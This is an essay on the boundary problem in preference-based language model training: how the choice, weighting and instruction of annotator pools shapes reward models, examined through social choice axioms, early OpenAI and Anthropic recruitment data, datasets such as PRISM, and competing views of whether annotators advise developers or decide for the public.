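# The boundary problem for annotator pools in preference-based AI training

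## Preference training and the fixed electorate of voting theory

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can then continue a sentence, but it repeats itself and sometimes writes harmful things, so in a later stage people judge its outputs and developers train it towards the ones those people prefer. A person whose judgments enter the training data is an annotator, and all the annotators together are the annotator pool.

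One annotator may prefer a blunt answer where another prefers a cautious one, but the developer has to produce a single model. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, deals with combining conflicting preferences into one decision, and since early 2024 a series of papers has applied it to language models. Its main tools are axioms, conditions that a reasonable way of counting votes should meet. Each axiom is about a fixed set of voters, called the electorate. The law fixes the electorate before a national election, whereas the developer of a language model fixes it by deciding whom to recruit. Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who belongs in the group that decides and how anyone could settle that legitimately.

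### How comparisons become training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) still calls the standard approach. The model writes two answers to a prompt, such as a request for advice about a noisy neighbour, and an annotator picks the better one. Some annotators rank several answers at once, and developers often split those rankings into pairs.

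The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. Annotators only ever see a tiny part of what a language model could write, and the reward model extends their judgments to the rest. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the formula puts the probability that an annotator prefers a at

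P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and rises towards 1 as a's score increases relative to the other. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible under the formula.

For a single pair the fit has an exact solution. Let p be the share of comparisons that favour a, and write d for r(a) − r(b). The quantity that training minimises, the loss, is then on average

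p ln(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − p) ln(1 + exp(d))

The slope of this curve at d is the predicted probability that a wins, minus p. It reaches zero exactly where prediction and observed share agree, which gives

r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 75 of 100 comparisons favour a, the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of zero. If all 100 favour a, no finite gap minimises the loss, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) handle this case in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* by accepting any ranking whose loss can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value.

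The annotators affect this result only through p, which depends on who they are. Suppose that 90% of city dwellers and 30% of villagers prefer a, and that everyone judges equally often. A pool with three city dwellers to every villager gives p = 0.75 and a gap of 1.10 in favour of a. With three villagers to every city dweller, p drops to 0.45, the gap becomes −0.20, and the reward model scores b higher. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns that in real pipelines, too, the effective score of an answer depends on who annotates which pairs.

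In the last step, the developer trains the language model to write higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the idealised case where training reaches its exact optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. For the single pair, this multiplies the odds of a over b by (p/(1 − p)) to the power β. A three-to-one split among annotators therefore triples the odds when β is 1 and multiplies them by 243 when β is 5, so a clear majority in the pool can become nearly uniform behaviour in the product.

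Direct preference optimisation, a newer variant, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly.

### The election reading

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue for treating this process as a collective choice. Annotators are the voters, their comparisons are the ballots, and the outputs are the alternatives. The training procedure is the voting rule, which turns all the ballots into one set of scores. The alternatives could be defined as the two answers on the screen, every possible answer to a prompt, or probability distributions over answers, since a chatbot picks its words partly at random. They could even be all possible models, with one for each setting of a network's parameters, though Conitzer and colleagues think that set is too unwieldy to reason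 about.

The rival view is statistical: RLHF methods normally assume one true reward function, which annotators perceive with some noise. If so, the make-up of the pool matters little as long as the annotators are careful, because their errors average out. This assumption has worked well for tasks on which people largely agree. Ge and colleagues object that people differ on many questions because they hold different values, in which case there is no single true reward function to perceive. How much the choice of pool matters therefore depends on which view fits the question the annotators face.

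Treating preference training as an election also shows which voting rule developers have been using, mostly without choosing it. Halpern and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda scores if the developer knows the exact share of annotators who prefer each answer to each other answer, and if the reward model can give every answer any score. In a Borda count, each voter gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it, so the rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win.

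Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, find the comparison between elections and preference training useful but stress how far the two differ. In a textbook election, every voter ranks all the candidates on a short, fixed list. Annotators see samples from an endless space of prompts and answers, and each judges a small fraction of the pairs, with no guarantee of which annotators see which pairs. An election also ends with a winner, whereas preference training ends with a function that must score answers nobody has compared.

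Preference training also differs from voting theory in who the voters are. Social choice theorists usually assume a fixed set of voters, all of whom vote, whereas annotators are a sample that may not represent the general population. Dai and Fleisig therefore model annotators as draws from an underlying population and restate the axioms to cover that whole population, including people who were never asked. This is an improvement for a system that has to serve people beyond its annotators, but the definitions work for any population, so someone still has to choose one.

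### Three axioms and their electorate

Write E for the electorate. The definitions below are the standard ones, with E made explicit.

| Term | Definition | Where E enters |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | A list giving each voter's preferences | One entry for each member of E and none for anyone else |
| Anonymity | The result does not change when voters swap preferences | The swaps are between members of E |
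| Weak Pareto | If every voter strictly prefers a to b, the result ranks a above b | "Every voter" means every member of E |
| Strong Pareto | If no voter prefers b to a and at least one strictly prefers a, the result ranks a above b | Both "no voter" and "at least one" range over E |

Names vary between papers. Ge and colleagues call weak Pareto "Pareto optimality", and Halpern and colleagues call it "unanimity". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses "Pareto efficiency" only for the strong version, which it states as a ban on selecting b. The weak and strong versions differ only when somebody is indifferent. An annotator who must pick one of two answers cannot record indifference, so the two versions are equivalent on forced-choice data.

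Who belongs to the electorate E affects what both Pareto conditions require. If E contains only Ana and Ben, and both prefer a to b, weak Pareto requires a to rank above b. Adding Chloe, who prefers b to a, removes that requirement. Under strong Pareto, a single member can settle the ranking if all the others are indifferent between a and b.

Conitzer and colleagues explain anonymity as the requirement that the result stay the same if two voters exchange ballots before handing them in. This rules out dictators and any weighting of some voters above others. They doubt that developers should always want it, since some annotators may be more experienced than others. In the loss used in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), every comparison contributes one term, so someone who judges 1,000 pairs contributes 1,000 terms and someone who judges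 ten contributes ten. Nothing changes if these two annotators exchange their completed answer sheets, but the scores may well change if they exchange opinions and each keeps the same workload. Anonymity in the sense of the table is therefore guaranteed only when all annotators judge the same pairs equally often, which real pipelines seldom arrange.

Anonymity is also cheap to satisfy. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system which ignores everybody treats everybody alike, so it passes.

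Weak Pareto is also a modest demand, since many annotators are unlikely to agree completely on a pair. Halpern and colleagues still defend studying it, arguing that a rule that overrides unanimous voters ignores the strongest possible consensus. Standard training can override unanimous annotators even within its own pool. If every answer has its own free score, the Borda result guarantees weak Pareto, but real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues proved that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, the fitted model can rank b above a even though every annotator prefers a. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the model may reverse a unanimous pair to better match other pairs that count for more in the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy found the same failure with richer reward functions, including polynomials of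 any fixed degree.

Ge and colleagues adapt Copeland's rule so that it satisfies weak Pareto with linear scores. Hollender and Kraiczy recover the axiom in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, compute the smallest corrections to individual scores that restore Pareto and majority conditions. Those corrections don't extend to answers outside the data, so they also fit a purely linear version, which had 16.12% fewer violations than the standard fit on one dataset of real preferences. They describe their guarantee as needing "no assumptions about the voters", which concerns the voters' preferences. Like all of these results, the theorem takes the set of voters as given.

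### Annotators, targets and the people affected

A bus company has to choose between two routes through a town. To learn what its 20,000 season-ticket holders want, it interviews 200 passengers on its morning buses. The 200 passengers correspond to the annotator pool, S. The ticket holders are the target population, the group that the sample's designer wants it to represent. The pool can include people outside the target population, such as a tourist with a day ticket. The affected population, N, is everyone whose interests the decision affects. It includes the passengers, people who live along the road and never take the bus, shops that could gain or lose customers, and families who will move in ten years from now.

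The company can go wrong in two ways. Morning passengers may want different things from ticket holders in general, and statisticians know a good deal about reducing that kind of error. But even a perfect sample of ticket holders would leave out the residents who never ride, and better sampling cannot fix that because the company chose its target population before it drew the sample. A chatbot's developer can make the same two errors. It might recruit contractors to stand in for its users, but the chatbot also affects people who don't use it, such as a tenant whose landlord drafts an eviction letter with it.

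Writers on preference training place the line differently. Halpern and colleagues describe the task as generalising from sampled annotators to a broader population of users. Conitzer and colleagues take as given the population whom the system will affect, and ask for a smaller group whose feedback approximates theirs. Wojtowicz and colleagues use one set of numbers for who labels which training examples and a separate set of weights for whose welfare counts once the system is in use, so a person who labels nothing can still have a positive weight. Both sets, though, apply to a list of people that the modeller has already drawn up.

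The word "every" in weak Pareto therefore covers different groups in different papers. For Ge and colleagues, it means the participants who submitted rankings. For Dai and Fleisig, it means a population that includes people nobody has asked. For Bachmann and colleagues, it means all affected parties except the company that controls the system, and these parties are typically not annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness, as the voters instead of people. The mathematics allows each of these choices. A developer that proves its training satisfies weak Pareto has proved it for one electorate, most likely the annotators it recruited, but the model affects a much larger population.

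## How developers choose annotators and whom they get

A developer hires its annotators. It picks a labour platform, a country and a language, sets the pay, tests applicants and decides how much work to give the people who pass. Developers make these choices mostly to control costs and improve the data, but the choices also determine whose preferences are used to train the model.

Two early papers describe the process in unusual detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes a similar project at Anthropic, which later released the Claude models.

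### Platforms, countries and languages

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies data labellers. Anthropic recruited mostly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do small online tasks for pay, and partly through Upwork. On MTurk it accepted only US-based workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had also tried the general and international workforce, but excluded it after finding the data considerably worse, a judgment based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

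OpenAI and Anthropic both surveyed their annotators. At OpenAI, 19 people replied, about half of the annotators, so each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in the results. Anthropic reported results separately for its "select" annotators, who regularly received high-priority work, and for the rest.

| | OpenAI (19 replies) | Anthropic, general (115) | Anthropic, select (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
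| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or over | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |

Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of OpenAI's respondents, and Americans 17%. The two companies wanted similar assistants, yet OpenAI relied heavily on young people from South and Southeast Asia and the other company on white Americans. The difference probably comes more from the hiring channels than from any view about whom the models should serve.

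Other developers noticed the mismatch but measured it against different groups. Google acknowledged in *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on one of its dialogue models, that its annotators might not fully reflect the user base, since people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, set a more demanding standard by saying that where people might disagree about what a model should do, the annotators should include members of the groups it will affect. OpenAI's survey of 21 annotators for that project found they were more likely to be white and American.

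Language narrows the pool further. At least 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and annotators sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in other languages. OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model, and those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The annotators therefore chose between answers but had little say over the prompts. Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts as well as judging the answers.

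### Screening tests and disagreement

Everyone in OpenAI's training pool had passed a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and OpenAI compared the results with its researchers' own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these replies from 1 to 7. OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

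A test like this selects annotators partly by how they judge responses. Suppose a developer sets 20 questions and requires at least 15 answers that match its researchers' own. A candidate who agrees with the researchers on 80% of such questions has a probability of about 0.80 of passing, while one who agrees on 70% has a probability of about 0.42. If two groups differ in this way and send equal numbers of applicants, the group closer to the researchers gets about two-thirds of the places.

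An annotator who misreads a simple instruction should fail a screening test, but one who ranks a blunt answer above a polite one may just have different tastes. A developer can't use an agreement rate to tell the two apart.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic spot-checked annotators' writing instead of screening for agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that labels from a varied crowd would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. When they later compared labels on about 320 examples, annotators and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

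That low figure may mean that the annotators were careless, or that they contributed views that OpenAI's test would have removed. Anthropic's method also filtered annotators, since a preference for sophisticated writing probably favours educated people who are comfortable in English. Anthropic limited the annotators' freedom somewhat by telling them that lying isn't helpful and by discussing difficult cases with the select group on Slack.

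Developers can keep filtering annotators after hiring them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) counts whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers among the basic design decisions. He argues that developers should choose annotators according to whether their role is to extend the developer's judgment, supply evidence or exercise authority.

### How much each annotator counts

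Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data. The researchers assessed these prolific annotators first and invited those with the most sophisticated and varied conversations to continue.

Such concentration can be measured by the effective number of voters, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is annotator i's share of all judgments. If 100 people contribute equally, the effective number is 100. If 20 people contribute 4% each, they add 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 to the sum, so the effective number cannot exceed about 31, however many others share the remaining 20%. This limit is lower if the 20 people split their 80% unequally. For comparison, Anthropic's demographic survey covered 143 people.

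The method of payment affected these shares. About half of the select group came from each platform, but the MTurk annotators usually produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. On average, each of them therefore contributed four to six times as many comparisons as an Upwork annotator. MTurk pays by the task, which rewards quick conversations, whereas Upwork allows hourly pay. The MTurk annotators also chose to do more work. Anthropic tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, so low pay does not explain the gap.

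OpenAI removed one source of unequal weight. Its contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the training loss divides by the number of pairs so that longer rankings don't count more than shorter ones. But to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. For those pairs, the observed share p is 0 or 1, and the reward model can moderate that person's verdict only by learning from similar pairs that other people judged.

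OpenAI also dropped ties, and Anthropic dropped comparisons that the annotator had given the weakest available degree of preference. An annotator who sees hardly any difference between two answers therefore has no say on that pair, so the group of annotators whose preferences count changes from one pair to the next.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT followed

Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned their model to the preferences of their contractors and of the customers who supplied the prompts. They also include themselves, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. They write that the customers do not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

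While collecting training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations they reversed the order. The same 40 people could therefore have produced a different reward model under different instructions, so an outsider cannot tell from a list of annotators alone whose priorities the model learned.

Ouyang and colleagues also suggest that developers may want to give more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. But most comparisons in their data had only one annotator, so the data could seldom be used to find where such a group disagreed with the other annotators.

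### A pool with recorded backgrounds

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes an attempt to recruit more broadly and to link feedback to the people who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from a range of countries and backgrounds, including one sample matched to the UK census and another to the US census. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their familiarity with language models and how they wanted the models to behave. They then talked to the models, with an emphasis on topics that involve values or divide cultures, and scored the answers.

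PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, a little over five per person, and 68,371 scored answers. The work was spread far more evenly across participants than in Anthropic's data. A pseudonymous identifier links each score to the participant's profile, so researchers can change whose preferences count after the data is collected, for example by keeping only the US sample. Some have used PRISM to simulate panels chosen by lottery.

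PRISM's census samples cover two countries, and a sample can match a census on the recorded traits but differ from the population in other ways. Everyone in PRISM speaks English and does paid online tasks. A US retiree who has never used a crowdwork site may know and want different things from the participant who matches them demographically.

### Whether a different pool changes the result

The InstructGPT project included an early test of how much the choice of annotators matters. OpenAI hired a second group through the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and used none of their judgments for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened annotators who had produced the training data. Its members agreed with one another in 77.3% of cases, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators.

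In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out. The difference is small, and even 72.4% is no higher than the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

This is close to a null result, and it counts against the idea that InstructGPT merely reflects the quirks of 40 people. But it is a weak test of the boundary. All the annotators came through the same two vendors. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people with opposed values could still agree that InstructGPT was better. Few of the questions were contentious. OpenAI's contractors marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgment.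 Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on questions that divide people.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied answers that differ in values. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers in a local language. The researchers had curated three of the answers, two at opposite ends of a value scale and one in the middle, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

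Most prompts concerned one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the middle but spread widely in every direction. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to an annotator's values, and a developer that hires a few people from each country may still miss much of the range of values within those countries.

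Some of that spread may be noise. If the two scales had equal numbers of prompts, each participant would have answered about seven per scale. The average score of someone choosing at random among the three curated answers would then have a standard deviation of about 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default answer, so it omits some evidence that people are content with ordinary model output.

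The evidence for a gap between people and models is stronger. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same prompts, then used another model to place the answers on the two scales. That model agreed with their hand-made labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of the human scores were at or above the lowest model score on both scales. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

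The similarity between candidate answers limits what a model can learn from any annotator pool. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement and both answers offer secular comfort. A religious annotator can pick the kinder one but can't show a preference for an answer that mentions faith. Recruiting another thousand religious annotators would not help, because they would still not be shown the comparison on which they differ from other annotators.

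Zhang and colleagues found this problem even in PRISM, whose answers came from 21 models. The four training methods they tried all struggled to learn preferences along the two scales from those answers. All four improved when the researchers instead prompted a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of answer sets with at least one traditional option rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented option rose from 30% to 53%.

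The team used this technique to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can see disagreements they would miss if a single contractor judged each set.

These results show that people's values affect which answers they choose, and that the answers on offer affect what a model can learn. They do not show how much a finished model would change if its developer hired annotators in Brazil instead of the United States. To measure this, a researcher would have to give two pools the same prompts, answers and instructions, train a model on each pool's judgments and compare the two. OpenAI's experiment with outside annotators did not train a second model, and Zhang and colleagues' training experiments varied the answers rather than the annotators' country.

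### What developers disclose now

Developers have published much less about their annotators since 2022. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to review the public documentation of six model families, including models as recent as GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. He found that most of what is publicly known about how developers hire annotators comes from the earliest papers.

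OpenAI gives no further details on how it hires annotators for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 refer to "several data work platforms" that engage and manage its workers. Google writes that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for certain data projects, but doesn't make clear whether these include preference data. Google's documents for its openly released Gemma models and Alibaba's documents for Qwen contain nothing about hiring. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but didn't disclose the number of annotators or their demographics.

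An outsider can't tell whether a recent model learned from general crowdworkers or from specialists such as doctors and programmers, or how many judgments each group supplied. Chalkidis could examine only what companies publish, and the companies may well keep better records internally. Coyne finds that technical reports often contain only partial justification for annotation choices, or none.

Ouyang and colleagues report that customers wrote the prompts for InstructGPT and contractors ranked the answers. Chalkidis misreads the customer entries in InstructGPT's data table as preferences collected from customers.

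Some judgments come from people the developer never hired. Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons drawn from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. On StackExchange and Reddit, users' votes served as the preferences. Meta supplemented the comparisons it collected for Llama 2 with StackExchange data and comparisons that Anthropic had published, so the judgments of Anthropic's 20 busiest annotators probably helped train Meta's model.

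### Labels from written principles

Developers increasingly replace human judgments with a model's. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers write a set of principles, and a language model criticises and revises its own answers using them. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and those comparisons train the reward model. By 2024 Meta reported that most of its training data for Llama 3's later stages came from models, and Chalkidis concludes that the same is now true more generally.

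When a model compares two answers by applying written principles, no annotator has compared them, so the annotator pool in the strict sense can be empty. The people at the company who choose and word the principles then have the most direct influence on what the trained model learns. Earlier annotators may keep some influence, because the model that applies the principles has usually learned from human comparisons itself.

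Anthropic says this is more open because anyone can read a list of values, whereas values learned from thousands of comparisons stay implicit. It drew some of its principles from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which it considered one of the most representative sources available because the drafters represented different legal and cultural traditions. It included other principles to get the model to consider non-Western perspectives. But Anthropic's staff decided which texts to use and how to turn them into instructions.

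Outsiders can still contribute to the written principles that a model uses to label answers. With Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights. Chalkidis thinks it most likely came from a study in which members of the public asked for AI systems that understand and adapt to people with disabilities. The participants did not need to compare answers to have this effect, and their principle can influence every label the model produces on the subject.

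## Whether annotators advise the developer or decide for the public

Annotators are paid workers. A soft-drink company pays tasters for advice, which it may ignore if it prefers its own recipe. If annotators are like tasters, a developer that hires 40 contractors has made a staffing decision, and there may be no boundary problem to solve.

Pay doesn't settle whether annotators advise or decide, because jurors and members of parliament are paid too. The difference is whether someone in charge can overrule the group when they think it got it wrong. The drinks company can overrule its tasters, but a judge normally can't convict someone whom the jury has acquitted. Coyne's three models of annotation differ on this point. Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. Under evidence, they inform the designers about matters of fact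 or what the public thinks. Under authority, they decide as representatives of the public, and the designers have reason to comply even when they disagree.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether to smack a four-year-old who keeps hitting his sister. Answer A advises against it and suggests alternatives. Answer B explains that families differ and leaves the choice to the parent. A developer shows both answers to 100 annotators, and 70 prefer A. Eighty of the annotators live in countries where smacking is illegal, and 64 of those prefer A. The other 20 live where smacking is legal and common, and only 6 of them prefer A.

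### Extension

If the designers' policy leaves lawful parenting decisions to parents, b is the right answer for parents in the second group of countries, and an annotator who chose a for such a parent made a mistake. The developer can correct the label, rewrite the instructions or replace the annotator. Coyne thinks designers then have no reason not to overrule annotators, whose only task was to reproduce the designers' view.

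The right pool therefore consists of people who can predict well what the designers would say. It makes sense to test applicants against the designers' own labels, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and disagreement among annotators is noise that a majority verdict can remove. Being unrepresentative is not in itself a flaw in a pool, and annotators who resemble the designers will probably do the job better.

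The boundary question then becomes what entitles a few employees who design a chatbot to decide how it advises millions of parents. Coyne gives two reasons in their favour. A company has an interest in its own reputation, and perhaps in its own speech, so it has some right to decide how its product talks. It is also clear who must answer for any harm if the company makes all the decisions. But he sees a risk of elitism and paternalism when an arbitrary few decide matters of public importance. The first reason works well for whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, but is much weaker for advice about smacking, which affects children who have no dealings with the company.

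### Evidence about facts

The developer might instead want to know whether smacking makes children less aggressive. The 70 votes for a then count only to the extent that the annotators know about the subject, and a few child psychologists could be more informative than all 100 annotators. Coyne would let the developer favour people with relevant expertise and even exclude the rest.

A larger pool helps only under certain conditions. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, assumes that voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 78% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is almost always right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 35% of the time, and adding more annotators of the same kind makes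 the result less accurate. Independence matters because 100 psychologists who all learned the same mistaken theory are little more reliable than one.

Diversity therefore matters more here than matching a population. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. Adults whose parents smacked them may recognise harms that others miss. A developer needs some of them in the pool, but not in proportion to their numbers.

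Disagreement can still be a sign of error, and some developers treat it that way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an open dataset of comparisons whose annotators needed relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming questions. Three to five people scored each item, and the dataset records the rounded average of the three scores that agree most. This is reasonable for a bug in a program. But suppose five people score the smacking answers at 2, 2, 1, −3 and −3, where positive numbers favour answer a. The procedure discards the two −3s, which are the strongest views, and records a 2, although the average of all five scores is −0.2.

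### Evidence about public opinion

Under this version of the evidence model, the developer wants to know what people would like a chatbot to tell the parent. It can recruit a representative sample, or people who are unusually good at judging what others think. The developer is now trying to measure how opinion is split, so Coyne recommends training on the percentage instead of the majority verdict. He also advises against using agreement between annotators as a test of quality.

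The 80–20 mix of countries is a sampling error if the developer wants to represent a different mix. Suppose the annotators are typical of their own group of countries, so that 80% of people in the first group and 30% in the second prefer *a*.

| Share of target population living where smacking is illegal | Share preferring a | Score gap, r(a) − r(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
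| 20% | 40% | −0.41 |

The better-scoring answer changes from a to b even though no annotator changes their mind. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that whoever creates a dataset of people's beliefs must first establish whom it should represent. They add that a representative picture of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. Sap and colleagues (2021), whom they cite, collected judgments of toxic language from 641 people, but on only 15 examples.

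Preference training usually falls short of this standard. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compare preference training with survey research and find weaknesses in how developers define the population, combine answers and interpret them. They also point out that developers tell annotators in advance what good behaviour is, which a pollster would avoid.

Even a perfect sample may not reveal public opinion, because people often answer questions they have no settled view on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This is a good reason to distrust the raw percentages, but removing people also changes the sample, so a developer would need to check whether the filter removes some groups more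 often than others.

### Authority

Under the authority model, the 70 votes can settle the matter even if the designers and the psychologists all favour b. Annotators' judgments count because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are right. Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point for combining their votes, particularly when the losing side could win on other questions. A minority that loses every time has a stronger complaint, and its votes may need extra weight.

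No single annotator has this kind of authority. Coyne thinks a group of them could gain it, provided the group is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

One objection is that the developer still hires these legislators, writes their questions and chooses how to count their votes. Coyne replies that institutions often create bodies that can constrain them, as governments do with independent agencies, and that a developer could set up the process and then not interfere. Paid annotators can therefore have authority, but how much depends on what the developer lets them decide. A legislature has little authority if it can only choose between two drafts written by someone else. Bachmann and colleagues argue that collective control of AI also depends on who takes part at which stage,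 which design decisions are open to them and how their input affects the outcome.

An unrepresentative pool does more damage here than in an opinion survey. If people from countries where smacking is common have too few places, the developer both misjudges public opinion and denies them their share of the decision. Inconsistent answers are also harder to justify discarding, because citizens who vote on a whim are still entitled to vote. To choose a row of the table, the developer has to establish which people are entitled to decide, not just which population is useful to study, so the boundary problem applies in full.

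### Mixed roles and misplaced responsibility

Annotators can't know which role they have unless the developer tells them. For the smacking question, the developer could ask which answer best fits company policy, which is more accurate, which most people would prefer, or which the chatbot should be allowed to give. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne objects that this leaves open whose idea of harmlessness they should apply. Some annotators may have guessed at company policy while others gave their own opinion, and the data doesn't show who did which.

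Two experiments suggest that such differences in wording matter. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second, and 0.15 in the third, so the short definition was not enough to make people set their own views aside.

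Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that participants were less likely to report that a rule had been broken than to report the features that would break it. They asked some participants whether a dog in a picture had certain features, such as being large, and asked others whether it broke a building's rule against dogs with those features. Similar tests on clothing, school meals and online comments gave the same result. For meals and dogs, the average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points. Models trained on the factual answers then found too many violations. A developer that asks annotators what an answer contains therefore can't assume that it has learned what they would forbid.

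A developer can combine some of the roles. Coyne regards evidence and authority as generally compatible. He cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts carry weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Extension usually conflicts with evidence, since the designers' opinion and the facts are different targets. The two are compatible when the designers themselves want to follow the facts or public opinion.

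He thinks extension and authority are incompatible. Representatives of the public have authority only if they are independent of the designers, and a developer removes that independence when it selects people who agree with it, trains them on its own examples or overrules them. Suppose the developer in the smacking case uses the question as a screening test and keeps only the annotators who choose b. Thirty remain, 16 from countries where smacking is illegal and 14 from the others. The pool now looks far more balanced than before. The developer could truthfully report that a geographically balanced group unanimously preferred b, even though its own screening determined that result.

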